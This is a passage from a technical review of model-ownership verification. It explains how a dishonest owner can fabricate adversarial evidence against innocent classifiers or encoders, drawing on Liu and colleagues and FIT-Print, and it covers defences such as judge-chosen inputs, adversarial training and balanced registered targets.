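### Accusers who choose their own evidence

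This section has so far assumed that the owner is honest. But in most of these methods the owner chooses the test inputs, and a dishonest owner can choose inputs on which an independently trained model will fail the test.

Liu and colleagues showed how to do this for classifiers. In the schemes they attacked, an owner typically registers a set of images with wrong labels that only the owner's model and its copies should return. The registration includes a timestamped commitment, a code that fixes the contents without revealing them. The dishonest accuser proceeds as follows:

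1. Train a model of their own, and a few independent ones, on data like the data a rival would use.
2. Alter 100 images slightly so that all these models misclassify them.
3. Register the images and the wrong labels as evidence.
4. Wait for a rival to release a model, and accuse its maker.

The attack works because images altered to fool several models often fool others too. The accuser doesn't need access to the rival's model, which may not exist yet. The table shows the percentage of images to which each innocent model assigned the registered wrong label. Liu and colleagues set each threshold to the average of scores from independent models and copies.

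| Innocent model | Match with the evidence | Threshold, a watermark | Threshold, a fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 classifier | 94.3 | 29.0 | 57.5 |
| Ten-class ImageNet classifier | 72.6 | 23.5 | 30.0 |
| Amazon's face-analysis service | 68.4 | 42.4 | 28.5 |

The false claims also passed these average thresholds for the other four schemes tested. Preparing the images took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the helper models.

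In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked tests that compare outputs, which are closer to the tests for encoders. In their attack, the accuser alters images to make them unusually easy to classify, so every competent classifier gives nearly the same confident answer. For one such test, this reduced the average distance between the accuser's model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for genuine derivatives.

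These experiments all used classifiers, but an accuser could do something similar with encoders. Suppose half the test inputs are near-identical pictures of one cat and the other half are near-identical pictures of one truck. After centring, every encoder that separates the two puts the cats at some point $u$ and the trucks at $-u$. The inner products then have the same pattern for all such encoders, so the CKA between any two of them is close to 1. For dataset inference, the accuser could present photographs from one camera as private training data and photographs from another as fresh data.

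### Committing to evidence, and checking it

An accuser who registers evidence before the rival's model appears can't fit the evidence to that model. A check against controls wouldn't expose such fitting, because evidence made for one model can leave other independent models unaffected. But the attack above succeeds despite the timestamps, so registering evidence early isn't enough by itself.

A judge can also run the accuser's evidence on independent models and reject it if it implicates them too. These models again serve as a control group, this time to protect against fraud as well as error. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser who files many disputes could learn to imitate the judge's models and prepare evidence that does not implicate them. They suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for them.

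A stronger remedy is for the judge to choose the inputs. This works well for fingerprints, because the owner only needs to register the model and the judge can generate the evidence if a dispute arises. For encoders, the judge could draw the test inputs for POSTER or CKA at random from a public collection. With trigger-word watermarks, the judge would have to choose the words before the owner sold any embeddings. The remedy doesn't work for dataset inference, because the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand.

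The maker of an honest model can also defend against false evidence by using adversarial training. On CIFAR10, this reduced the match with false evidence from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the 29.0% threshold for one of the watermarks. It also reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as normal training.

### FIT-Print's registered target

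Shao and colleagues restrict what can count as evidence. The owner registers a target in advance, such as a logo made of 256 black or white squares, and makes tiny changes $r_i$ to 256 images $x_i$ so that the model $M$ reproduces it. In one version, each image gives one bit:

$$b_i=\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{sim}(M(x_i+r_i),M(x_i))-\cos(\pi/8)\big)$$

The bit is $+1$ if the change barely affects the output and $-1$ if it affects it strongly. A suspect matches if at most 80 of the 256 bits are wrong. If an innocent model's bits were fair coin flips, the probability of a match would be

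$$\sum_{d=0}^{80}\binom{256}{d}\frac{1}{2^{256}}\approx10^{-9}$$

An innocent model's bits are probably nearly all $+1$ rather than random, though, because the changes are tiny and made for another model, so they should hardly move its output. A dishonest accuser could then register a target that is 75% $+1$. An innocent model would get only 25% of the bits wrong, which counts as a match. The organisation that registers targets could prevent this by requiring equal numbers of $+1$ and $-1$, or by choosing the target itself.

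In the published tests, Shao and colleagues identified all 48 derived models, including eight made by extraction, and flagged no independent models in 144 checks. Five older methods that also needed only query access flagged independent models in 4.0% to 39.6% of the same checks. These checks also leave out the hardest controls, which are independent models that share both the victim's architecture and its dataset.

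FIT-Print's test, like ArmSSL's, compares two outputs of the same model, so it would survive the same alterations if it were used on embeddings. Shao and colleagues did not try it on encoders, and an extracted encoder might not respond to such small input changes as its victim does.
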